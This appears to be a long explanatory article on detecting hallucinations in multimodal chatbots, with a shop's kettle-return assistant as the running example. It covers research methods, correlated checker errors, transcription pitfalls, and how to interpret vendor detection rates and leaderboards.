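An image detector searches a single picture, while a video detector may need evidence from frames that are far apart. To check "the customer filled the kettle before switching it on", it has to find both actions and compare their times. Yang and colleagues examined 50 misclassified samples for each task and found that most video errors involved the order of events, missing intermediate steps or wrong causes. Image errors mostly involved small or partly hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes.

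The main difficulties with sound were separating overlapping sources and interpreting ambiguous noises. A recording of a kettle in a busy kitchen might contain a rattle, a tap and a radio, and audio models may be unable to identify which noise comes from the kettle.

The ranking also reflects the quality of the available models. The largest vision experts have more than 70 billion parameters, while Qwen2-Audio, one of the three audio experts, has about 7 billion. When the team replaced the large video experts with versions of 7 and 8 billion parameters, macro-F1 on video fell by 14 to 16 points, to about 60, well below the 74.1 for sound. Sound may therefore not be inherently harder to check, and better audio models could narrow or reverse the gap.

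### What a check costs in time and money

Yang and colleagues estimate the following averages per sample:

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 checking without tools | about 3 s | $0.02 |
| UNIHD (images only) | about 12 s | $0.08 |
| OmniHallu, full pipeline | about 15 s | $0.12 |
| OmniHallu with a small verifier first | about 6 s | $0.05 |

The small verifier is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labelled claims and the experts' verdicts. It labels a claim as supported or unsupported, or abstains. If its confidence in a label exceeds 85%, the software accepts the label and skips the experts. As a result, only 34.2% of samples needed the full set of experts.

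This mode had a macro-F1 of 80.5, higher than the full pipeline's average of 77.5 across all six tasks, so the figure probably covers only images or a similarly easy subset. Compared with the full pipeline's 83.0 on image descriptions, the loss would be about 2.5 points. The verifier starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and video but not sound, so the shop may not get the same saving for recordings.

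Yang and colleagues describe six seconds as near-real-time. In a written chat, a customer who has just uploaded a receipt might accept that wait for an answer about a refund, but it would be annoying on every message, and 15 seconds would be worse. On the phone, even six seconds of silence is long enough for the caller to wonder whether the line has dropped, whichever delivery mode the voice agent uses. OmniHallu is a research system, and commercial multimodal guardrails, such as Aporia's, may have different delays.

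The photograph arrives with the question, so the shop can save time by having a text reader extract the product name and date while the model is still writing. The guardrail then only has to compare two pieces of text. But if the answer mentions something in the photograph that the shop didn't expect to need, the guardrail has to go back to the image.

### Agreement between meaning and location

A method that needs less computation checks only whether an object is present. Suppose the customer also sends a photograph of the kettle on a kitchen counter, and the chatbot again calls it a toaster. An object detector may give "toaster" a fairly high score because the kettle is shiny, and rewording the search phrase as "a photo of a toaster" can change the score.

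Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore search for each object with four phrases of the same meaning. If the object is really there, all four searches should give a good score and point to the same place. The method combines these two signals in one score:

S = √(M × L), where L = p × o × d

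M is the average of the best match scores from the four searches. L measures agreement on location. To calculate it, the software takes the best box from each search and finds the largest group of overlapping boxes. p is the share of the four boxes in that group, and o is their average overlap (the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover). The last term, d, measures how clearly each best box outscores the runner-up in the same search, and equals 0.5 if they tie.

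With invented numbers for the kitchen photograph, the calculation could look like this:

| Quantity | "toaster" | "kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| Average match score, M | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Share of boxes in one place, p | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average overlap, o | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Lead over the runner-up, d | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Location score, L | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Final score, S | 0.20 | 0.72 |

If the final score is below a threshold, the software deletes the object from the text or replaces it with a neutral word. "Your toaster" could become "your item". The rest of the answer stays the same, including the wrong "60 days".

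Ren and colleagues tested the method on captions for 500 photographs. With the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned at least one invented object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. As a control, they deleted the same number of objects at random, which reduced the share to 43.4%. About a third of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects, and the rest from choosing the right ones to delete.

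The method also deletes correct words. In a closer analysis of the same captions, the software removed 464 object claims, but the captions contained only 373 clear hallucinations. At least 91 of the deleted claims therefore described objects that were present or whose label was ambiguous.

A separate test used yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% in the hardest cases, where the absent object often appears together with the visible ones, but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% when the absent object was chosen at random. The extra check seems to help when the model is likely to guess from context, and to slightly lower accuracy when the model is already reliable.

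On a consumer graphics card, writing the caption took 2.36 seconds per image and the check added 0.37 seconds, a short enough delay for a text chat. The method covers only objects from a fixed vocabulary, so the shop would have to supply a list of its products. It ignores attributes, relations and events, and is weaker on small, hidden or repeated objects. If a photograph shows two kettles, the four searches may find different ones and make a correct claim look doubtful.

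### Signals inside the vision-language model

An operator that hosts its own model can avoid most of the delay by using signals the model already produces, such as token probabilities, activations and attention. Attention determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. If little attention goes to the image when the model writes "toaster", the word may come from patterns learned in training rather than from the photograph.

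*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton (2026), tested seven detectors that use a model's internal signals. It compared them with a deliberately crude rule that gives an object a higher hallucination score the later it appears in the caption. Across six models, the rule had an average AUC of 0.80. The best detector reached 0.81, and the two that used only token probabilities reached 0.70 and 0.72.

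The rule works because models usually describe large, obvious things first and small background objects later, and they get the small objects wrong more often. To test whether the detectors depended on the same pattern, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it towards the start of the caption. In a control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object's position roughly the same. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone explained about 93% and 98% of the change in score for the two attention-based detectors.

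They then gave the detectors a blank grey image with the original captions. A detector that uses the image should fail this test, because nothing in the caption matches the image. The token-probability detectors dropped to about chance or below. The attention-based ones barely changed, so they had apparently made little use of the image when scoring the captions.

This dependence made the attention-based detectors unreliable when the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Hallucinations then appeared earlier, and the detectors performed close to chance. The same failure could happen in a support chat. If "toaster" is the wrong object in "Yes, your toaster can be returned", the error is the third word, so a detector that relies on position would miss it.

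The signals are more useful together. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that used all seven detectors and the word's position had an AUC of 0.89, about 0.06 higher than position alone. The token-probability detectors improved the classifier even though they were weak on their own. This result comes from ordinary captions, so the shop would still need to test the combination on its own short replies.

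Other research suggests that the model often contains useful visual information even when it answers wrongly. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used small probes to look for the evidence that a correct answer required. They estimate that the model had encoded this evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of errors by a LLaVA model and 70.0% of errors by a Qwen model, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. A model can thus encode that an object is a kettle and still write "toaster". A detector that reads the visual evidence directly might catch errors like this that a detector measuring the amount of attention misses.

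### Checkers with the same blind spot

As with text, asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of hallucinations. If their misses are independent, at least two of them miss the same hallucination 10.4% of the time, so a majority vote cuts the misses by about half. If all three fail on the same images, the vote still misses 20%, and the shop pays for three checks that catch no more than one would.

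*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 vision-language models from eight families and found that their errors overlapped so much that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best single model was right. Counting votes within each family first, and then between families, raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

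Choosing models from different families therefore helps, but researchers disagree about how much. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlation between the errors of models with different architectures on a test of college-level questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. If errors continue to overlap more as models become more accurate, replacing weak checkers with strong ones will reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

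Even separately trained models can make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) contains examples where three independently trained models ignored the relevant part of an image and gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains why such errors are hard to notice: if the shared error is also consistent with the models' other answers, a checker has no contradiction to find.

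OmniHallu's design is exposed to this problem. Four models wrote the image descriptions in its test set, and three of them are also the experts that vote on those descriptions. The video and audio tests have the same overlap, so one of the voters was often judging its own description. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the experts share, and they found the audio models especially vulnerable.

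Repeated searches with one object detector have a similar limit. If the shop's kettle looks enough like a toaster, the detector may match all four of Ren and colleagues' phrases to it, and the agreement would make the wrong claim look well supported. For the receipt, a text reader and an order database would probably add more than another vision-language model, because they fail for different reasons. A text reader can misread a faded letter, but it doesn't report a toaster just because kitchens often have one.

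### What a transcript leaves out

A voice agent's reply can depend on what the caller said, so a guardrail that checks the transcript of the reply may also need a transcript of the caller, which can be wrong.

In OpenAI's voice system, a separate model normally transcribes the caller, while the voice model works from the audio. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example where the voice model correctly understood "auto accident" but the transcript reads "I had otoo accident". OpenAI advises developers to treat the caller's transcript as a rough guide and notes that it can arrive after the reply has started.

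For the shop, a mistake in a number would matter more. Suppose a caller says "I bought it fifteen days ago" and the transcript says "fifty". The voice agent correctly replies that the kettle can still be returned, but a guardrail that relies on the transcript would flag the reply. If the caller said "fifty" and the transcript said "fifteen", the guardrail would approve a return that the policy forbids.

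The operator can reduce such mismatches by having the voice model itself produce a second transcript. In OpenAI's examples, this cost three to five times as much as ordinary transcription when the model received only the caller's latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much with the whole conversation. Using the voice model's own transcript also makes the check less independent, because if the model misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript may well repeat the mistake.

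*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured how transcription affects detectors that receive no source text. The study used news articles, to some of which a language model had added errors. Software read the articles aloud, and speech recognition turned the recordings back into text, getting 7.3% of words wrong in English, 9.1% in Russian and 34.0% in Kazakh.

For two of the four detectors, accuracy fell further in languages with more transcription errors. One lost 0.2 points of F1 in English and 1.9 in Kazakh, while the other lost 4.5 in English and 9.4 in Kazakh. The remaining two showed no consistent pattern. The researchers removed digits before counting transcription errors, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes in dates, prices and return periods, which matter most to the shop.

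One of the two detectors was also unsuitable for chatbots because it largely detected machine-written style, which every chatbot reply has. In a test on Russian text, it flagged 35% of truthful articles written by people. It flagged all the same articles after a language model reworded them without changing any facts.

Even a perfect transcript contains only words. If a caller holds the phone next to a rattling kettle and asks whether the noise is normal, the transcript contains the question but not the rattle. It also omits tone, so a sarcastic "great, that's really helpful" looks like praise. If the agent states that the caller is satisfied, that claim would pass a check against the transcript.

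Sending the audio to a checker may not solve this. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested six audio models on emotion in speech. The models relied mainly on the words, tended to answer "neutral" when the words carried no emotion, and did badly when words and tone conflicted. Newer models may do better, but *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) cites several studies in which audio models stored information about the sound internally while their answers were close to chance or followed conflicting text. Veikherman and colleagues found that visual evidence went unused in a similar way. *Beyond the Transcript* proposes training small additions to the model so that it uses the sound, while keeping its answers about the spoken words close to the original.

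On a refund call, the shop can rely less on the transcript of the caller's speech by having the agent repeat the important details back. OpenAI's sample instructions for an insurance agent require this for every fact it collects. If the agent says "You bought the kettle 15 days ago, is that right?" and the caller agrees, the guardrail can take the number from the agent's own words. This takes the caller a few seconds, less time than OmniHallu's average check. Repeating details doesn't help with the recording of the rattling kettle, which the shop would do better to pass to a technician.

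## What does a detection rate of 94 or 98 per cent mean?

In May 2024 the software company Aporia advertised that its guardrails detected 94% of hallucinations, and seven weeks later it reported 98%. A detection rate is normally recall, the share of real hallucinations that a detector flags. Recall doesn't count the correct answers flagged by mistake, so an excellent detector and one that flags nearly every answer can both score 98%.

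### Aporia's announcements

On 29 May, Aporia (2024) launched guardrails for chatbots that handle images, video and sound, and said they "can detect and mitigate 94% of hallucinations before they reach users". Aporia didn't mention a test in the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Aporia introduces real-time guardrails for multimodal AI applications* (2024) repeated the number the same day and attributed it to the company.

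On 17 July, Aporia (2024) announced a benchmark report. In the press release, it reported detection rates of 98% for Aporia, 94% for GPT-4o and 91% for NeMo Guardrails, and an average delay of 0.34 seconds for Aporia. It described its results as "industry-leading recall rates". Aporia also claimed in the headline to outperform GPT-3.5, but the release included no detection rate for that model, no false positive rates and no description of the test data. The blog aggregator Plushcap's summary of Aporia's post about the benchmark repeats the delay and the ranking but adds nothing about false positives or data.

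The 91% for NeMo Guardrails is especially hard to interpret, because NeMo is a toolkit and its accuracy depends on which checks a developer installs. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), Rob Geada of the software company Red Hat tested NeMo on prompt injections, which are messages written to override a chatbot's instructions. A configuration that searched for text patterns caught 17% of them, and one that used a small classifier caught 82%. Aporia didn't specify in its release which configuration it tested.

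Aporia's May figure of 94% was for multimodal guardrails and covered both detecting and mitigating errors. The July figure of 98% covered only detection, and AIwire (2024) carried an announcement on 31 July that listed it as a feature of the product. Nothing indicates that Aporia used the same test for both figures, so the rise doesn't show that the product improved.

In December 2024, Coralogix (2024), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, announced that it had bought Aporia. Coralogix's current product page, *AI Hallucinations*, describes checks of whether the retrieved text fits the question, whether the answer comes from that text, and whether it addresses what the user asked, but doesn't give a detection rate.

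### Four possible outcomes

A detector's verdict on an answer has four possible outcomes:

| | Detector flags the answer | Detector passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer contains a hallucination** | Caught (true positive) | Missed (false negative) |
| **Answer is correct** | False alarm (false positive) | Correctly passed (true negative) |

The common measures are all ratios of these counts:

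- Recall = caught ÷ (caught + missed)
- Precision = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms)
- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed)
- F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

A guardrail can catch every hallucination (100% recall) by blocking every answer, but then its false positive rate is also 100% and the chatbot is useless. Geada gives the example of a two-line program that returns "BLOCK" for every message and gets a perfect score on any test that contains only risky messages. A program that flagged 98% of answers at random would have a recall of about 98%.

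Precision and recall also depend on which answers count as positives. In OpenAI's 2024 guide to building a hallucination guardrail, the code counts accurate answers as positives. The reported recall of 1.00 means that the guardrail passed every accurate answer, and the precision of 0.97 means that 97% of the answers it passed were accurate. If 97% of the test answers were accurate, a guardrail that passed everything would get the same scores. The guide concludes that its guardrail can "accurately identify hallucinations", but it does not report what share of the hallucinations the guardrail caught.

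### What happens to 10,000 answers

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month and 500 of them contain a hallucination, a base rate of 5%. A detector with 94% recall catches 470 of the 500 and misses 30. The effect on the other 9,500 answers depends on the false positive rate:

| | False positive rate of 10% | False positive rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers caught | 470 | 470 |
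| Hallucinated answers missed | 30 | 30 |
| Correct answers flagged | 950 | 190 |
| Correct answers passed | 8,550 | 9,310 |
| Precision | 33% | 71% |
| F1 | 49% | 81% |
| Share of delivered answers still hallucinated | 0.35% | 0.32% |

The last row assumes that the guardrail blocks every flagged answer. At either false positive rate, the share of delivered answers that are hallucinated falls from 5% to about a third of 1%. But more customers lose a correct answer when the false positive rate is higher. At 10%, the guardrail blocks about two correct answers for every hallucinated one.

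Raising recall from 94% to 98% would cut the misses from 30 to 10. But with a false positive rate of 10%, precision would rise only from 33% to 34%. The shop would probably notice a lower false positive rate more, because cutting it from 10% to 2% would prevent 760 correct answers a month from being wrongly flagged.

Accuracy can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. With a false positive rate of 10%, this detector classifies about 90% of answers correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify about 95% correctly.

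If only 1% of the shop's answers were hallucinated, the same detector would catch 94 of 100. With a false positive rate of 10%, it would also flag 990 correct answers, so its precision would be 9%. With a rate of 2%, it would flag 198, and its precision would be 32%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images and video, gives the general formula:

Precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

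Here b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. In the paper's example, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 48% when 1% of the items are synthetic.

Many published tests contain far more hallucinations than real traffic does, which inflates precision and F1. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a detector had a precision of 85.2%, but three in four of the test answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have given a precision of 75%. The detector caught 56.9% of the wrong answers and flagged 29.7% of the correct ones. If it kept those rates on the shop's traffic, where the base rate is 5%, its precision would be about 9%.

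*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,161 scientific peer reviews written by people, 20 of which contained hallucinations. One detector found all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, so 93% of its 272 flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 found 85% of the hallucinations and flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews (about three). A vendor could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 100% for the first detector, compared with 85% for Claude, but most operators would be better off with Claude.

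Language models don't always perform this well. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for fabricated citations, reports a precision of 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when 2% of citations are fabricated, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged were genuine. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 must have flagged genuine citations at about half the rate it flagged fabricated ones.

### Moving the threshold

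If a detector flags answers that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers, so a single detector can have many recall figures.

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, it catches one of the two hallucinations and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches both but also flags one of the three correct answers. Its recall rises from 50% to 100%, although the detector is the same.

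A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve. In the example, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it doesn't change when hallucinations simply become rarer. But it includes thresholds that no operator would use, such as one that flags half of all correct answers, and two detectors with the same AUC can have very different recall at a false positive rate of 2%.

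Lowering the threshold on OpenAI's document-store check catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers. In a test where half of the statements were bad, raising the default model's recall from 80% to 95% lowered precision only from 80.6% to 78.9%. The published figures imply that the share of good statements flagged rose from about 19% to 25%. On the shop's 10,000 answers, the lower threshold would catch 75 more hallucinations and flag about 580 more correct answers. Precision would be 18% at the higher threshold and 16% at the lower one.

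A company can also make its detector look better by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. A fair test fixes the threshold in advance, using separate data.

### Counting claims, answers or words

Suppose a detector catches 60% of false claims, and each hallucinated answer contains three of them. If it catches each claim independently of the others, it flags at least one in 94% of those answers (1 − 0.4³). The company could accurately report a detection rate of 60% of false claims or 94% of hallucinated answers.

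The 94% figure applies to a guardrail that blocks whole answers, because one flag is enough to stop an answer. The 60% figure matters more if the guardrail deletes only the flagged claims, since four in ten false claims would still reach the customer. Counting by answer also raises the false positive rate.

Detectors that mark individual words are harder still to compare. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) gives an example where the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00. The score depends on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences, and on the metric used with each.

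People also disagree about where a hallucinated passage starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English answers in which about 11 annotators each had marked the hallucinated text. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the majority view of the rest. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted matching characters, but 0.29 when the start and end of each marked passage had to match exactly. A detector as good as a typical annotator would therefore appear to fail most of the time under exact matching.

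### Easy errors and artificial errors

A detector's recall is higher when a test contains many obvious errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a small check of 50 samples against human labels, in which an automatic detector caught 98.9% of overt hallucinations but only 53.4% of subtler errors in the size of a number. If 90% of the errors in a test were overt and 10% were of the subtler kind, this detector's recall would be 94%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 76%. The shop's "60 days" is a wrong number in a fluent sentence, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

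Many tests use artificial errors because they are easy to produce and already labelled. Lin and colleagues, for example, had a language model insert false statements into real peer reviews. A detector can learn patterns typical of that model's writing and then do worse on mistakes that occur naturally.

*HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on artificial errors in restored images. On new artificial errors, its AUC was 0.91 when the error contradicted the original measurement and 0.77 when it didn't. On real output from restoration software, the AUC was 0.73. The detector still worked on real errors, but much less well than someone who saw only the 0.91 would expect. Artificial errors don't always inflate recall, though. Lin and colleagues trained their detector only on inserted errors, and it found all 20 real hallucinations, but its false alarms were the larger problem.

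It can be hard to tell whether artificial errors resemble real ones. *HALLMARK* compares artificial and real fabricated citations by title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine types of error, but there were only about five to 20 real examples of each type, which the researchers say is too few to conclude that the two groups are alike.

### Errors in the labels

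A test can only measure agreement with its labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Suppose half of the test answers are hallucinated and 15% of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect detector would have a measured recall of 85%, because 15% of the answers labelled as hallucinated would in fact be correct. A detector with few false alarms can reach a measured recall of 98% only if the labels are nearly free of errors or contain the same mistakes the detector makes.

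Detectors and labels often share mistakes when a language model wrote the labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with 15% label noise. Random errors made detectors look worse than they were, whereas errors from a language model's labels made detectors built on language models look better than they were. This may have happened with Microsoft's production service, which had higher measured precision when GPT-4 judged it than when a human reviewer did.

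Labels can also measure the wrong thing, because tests of factual questions often label an answer automatically by comparing it with a reference answer. Suppose the reference says that the kettle's manufacturer started in 1952, and the chatbot correctly adds the name of the town. A strict labeller may mark the answer as hallucinated because the town isn't in the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers, and finds that most errors in strict labels are correct answers marked as hallucinated. If a detector rightly passes such an answer, the test counts a missed hallucination.

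Some statements have no clear label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected wrong labels in fact-checking benchmarks and moved ambiguous statements to a separate set. Scores on the remaining statements are more trustworthy, but the test is easier than live traffic, where a guardrail still has to pass or block ambiguous answers. An operator should therefore ask how many cases a company removed from its test, and why.

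### How many hallucinations were in the test

If a detector catches 94 of 100 hallucinations in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from roughly 88% to 97%. If it catches 98, the interval is about 93% to 99%. The difference between Aporia's 98% and GPT-4o's 94% could therefore be due to chance if the test contained only 100 hallucinations. With 1,000 hallucinations, the interval for 94% would be about 92% to 95%, and a four-point gap would be convincing evidence of a real difference.

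The uncertainty in a recall figure depends on the number of hallucinations in the test, not the test's total size. Lin and colleagues used 1,161 reviews, but only 20 contained hallucinations. A system that found all 20 could still have a true recall of about 84%, and Claude's 85% has a confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. The false positive rates of 22.1% and 0.3% come from more than 1,100 reviews, so the difference between them is not in doubt.

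These intervals account only for random variation in which test cases were sampled, not for wrong labels or test questions that differ from what customers ask. They also assume that the test cases are independent, but 100 hallucinations about the same three documents provide less information than 100 about different documents.

The shop could avoid some of these problems by testing the detector on its own answers. Measuring precision is fairly easy because staff only have to review the flagged answers. Measuring recall takes more work because the missed hallucinations are among the answers that customers received. In the example with a false positive rate of 10%, staff would have to read about 286 delivered answers to find each missed hallucination. This is one reason companies build test sets with many hallucinations. Such a set can give a good estimate of recall and the false positive rate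 if its errors are realistic. The shop can then put both rates and its own base rate into the formula to estimate precision.

### Catching an error and correcting it

Aporia's May announcement combined detection with mitigation. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Checker Reliability*, Aporia's product could block a hallucinated answer, rephrase it or flag it for human review. The choice of response affects how many hallucinations reach customers.

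In the human review of Microsoft's service, rewriting fixed two-thirds of the correctly flagged hallucinations. If the shop's guardrail rewrote flagged answers at the same success rate, it would fix about 313 of the 470 hallucinations it caught. The other 157 would reach customers, along with the 30 that the detector missed. About 1.9% of the 10,000 delivered answers would then be hallucinated, roughly five times the share with blocking, even though the detector's recall is 94% in both cases. The rewriter would also process the 950 correct answers flagged by mistake and might introduce errors into some.

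Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend separate metrics for detecting, locating and correcting errors. For a customer, the most useful figure is the share of delivered answers that are false, with and without the guardrail. An operator also needs the share of correct answers that the guardrail blocks or damages.

### What to know before comparing two rates

Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, has built some of these precautions into its guardrail library. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the library treats two scores as comparable only if they used the same version of the dataset, labelling rule, metric, threshold policy and testing software. It can also mark a score when the detector was trained on the test dataset.

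The table lists the facts that a reader needs before comparing two hallucination detectors, and how much of this information Aporia and OpenAI published:

| Fact needed | Aporia's July 2024 press release | OpenAI's documentation for its document-store check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a hallucination | Not stated | A claim that the documents contradict or don't support |
| Unit of counting | Not stated | One statement |
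| Source of the test cases | Not stated | Statements written for the test about three companies |
| Number of hallucinated and correct cases | Not stated | 150 and 150 |
| Who labelled the cases | Not stated | Not stated |
| Any cases removed from the test | Not stated | Not stated |
| Overlap between training and test data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threshold | Not stated | Precision at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, without the thresholds |
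| False positive rate | Not stated | Not stated, but readers can calculate it |
| Version and settings of each competing product | Model names only | Names of four OpenAI models, no competing products |
| Share of caught errors that the guardrail corrects | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delay | 0.34 s on average | 7.1 s median for the default model |

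## How accurate are detectors in comparative tests?

Companies and researchers test detectors on different data, so the best way to compare detectors is to run them all on the same examples. In the largest current comparison, the leading systems score just under 80%, while random guessing would score 50%. Two guardrail companies have published comparisons in which their own products come first.

### LLM-AggreFact

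LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of claims. Each claim comes with a document and a human label showing whether the document supports it. The claims come from sources such as news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia and long answers to questions. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all the claims. The test set has 29,320 claims.

The leaderboard ranks detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims they catch and the share of supported claims they pass. It weights each dataset equally, although one supplies more than half of the claims and another supplies only 358.

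Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the leading scores as of 15 November 2026 alongside that of their own product:

| System | Average | RAGTruth | ExpertQA | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 87.8% | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% | 90.5% | 60.4% | 67.6% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% | 87.3% | 59.0% | 67.3% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% | 89.0% | 60.6% | 65.5% |
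| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% | 87.0% | 59.9% | 67.2% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5% | 89.2% | 60.2% | 63.9% |

All the systems except GauntletScore are decision models, a type of model that several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. GauntletScore checks each claim with two decision models and, in about four out of five cases, a larger general-purpose model. It counts a contradiction only if two of the models detect it.

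The systems' ranking means little because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide. GauntletScore's rank also depends on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.6% to 79.8%.

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They took more precautions than most vendors do. They finalized the system before the test, ran it once on every claim and published its verdicts. Other researchers can check the score but can't rerun the system, because the company keeps the code and the names of the three models secret.

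A detector with high balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. On RAGTruth, Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore caught 90.8% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 15.1% of supported ones. Only 7.8% of the claims were unsupported, so about two in three of its flags were wrong. One of the decision models inside GauntletScore, tested alone, had a lower balanced accuracy (85.8%), but about 48% of its flags were correct, compared with about 34% for GauntletScore. A shop that blocks every flagged answer might prefer that model, even though it catches only 78.9% of unsupported claims.

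### RAGTruth and FaithBench

RAGTruth is the dataset closest to the shop's chatbot, because its answers come from models that received source text. It has about 18,000 responses, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama, answered questions from web passages, summarised news articles and wrote text based on business data from the review site Yelp.

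Annotators marked the hallucinated words by hand. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the labels distinguish contradictions from baseless additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones.

*SIRIN* (2026) compares several kinds of detector on whole RAGTruth responses:

| Detector | AUC across the three tasks |
|---|---|
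| Qwen3-4B judge, trained on labelled examples | 0.92–0.94 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, no examples | 0.82–0.89 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B for each task | 0.83–0.88 |

Small classifiers did worse, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.82 on questions and 0.62 to 0.63 on summaries. Training on examples from the same dataset as the test gave the trained judge an advantage over GPT-5.4-mini. The shop could get a similar benefit by training a small judge on its own labelled answers, if it had enough of them.

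Results from different papers on RAGTruth are hard to combine. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not rank its detector against others because they were trained on different data and tested with different settings and metrics. RAGTruth's original annotators also missed some hallucinations. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, RAGTruth++ had two people independently review 408 samples, which increased the number of marked hallucinations.

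FaithBench is smaller and deliberately difficult. It contains 75 articles, chosen because detectors had often disagreed about summaries of them. Ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised each article. Human annotators then marked unsupported passages and separated harmful ones from "benign" ones, which are true but absent from the article.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, whose detector HHEM was in the test. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on FaithBench, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. HHEM scored 52.6% on whole summaries and 66.7% when the summaries were split into claims. HHEM was one of the detectors used to choose FaithBench's difficult articles, so FaithBench was probably harder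 for it than for o3-mini.

The team then gave the judge human-labelled summaries of the same article, written by the other nine models. With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The method, called FaithJudge, only works for documents that have labelled answers. But the shop's chatbot answers from the same returns policy every day, so staff could label a few dozen past answers about it and include them in the judge's instructions.

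### The Guardrails AI index

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks five hallucination detectors, with the publisher's own product first:

| Detector | Score | Listed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI Provenance LLM | 0.7662 | 4.2651 ms |
| Bespoke Labs MiniCheck | 0.7516 | 0.6898 ms |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | 0.6478 | 0.5270 ms |
| Vectara HHEM | 0.6318 | 0.5537 ms |
| Google Grounded Generation | 0.4961 | not given |

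The index labels its score column "Metric" and doesn't specify which metric in the text. The scores are most likely accuracy, since the conclusion says that Google and Microsoft "lag in accuracy", but they could also be F1 or AUC.

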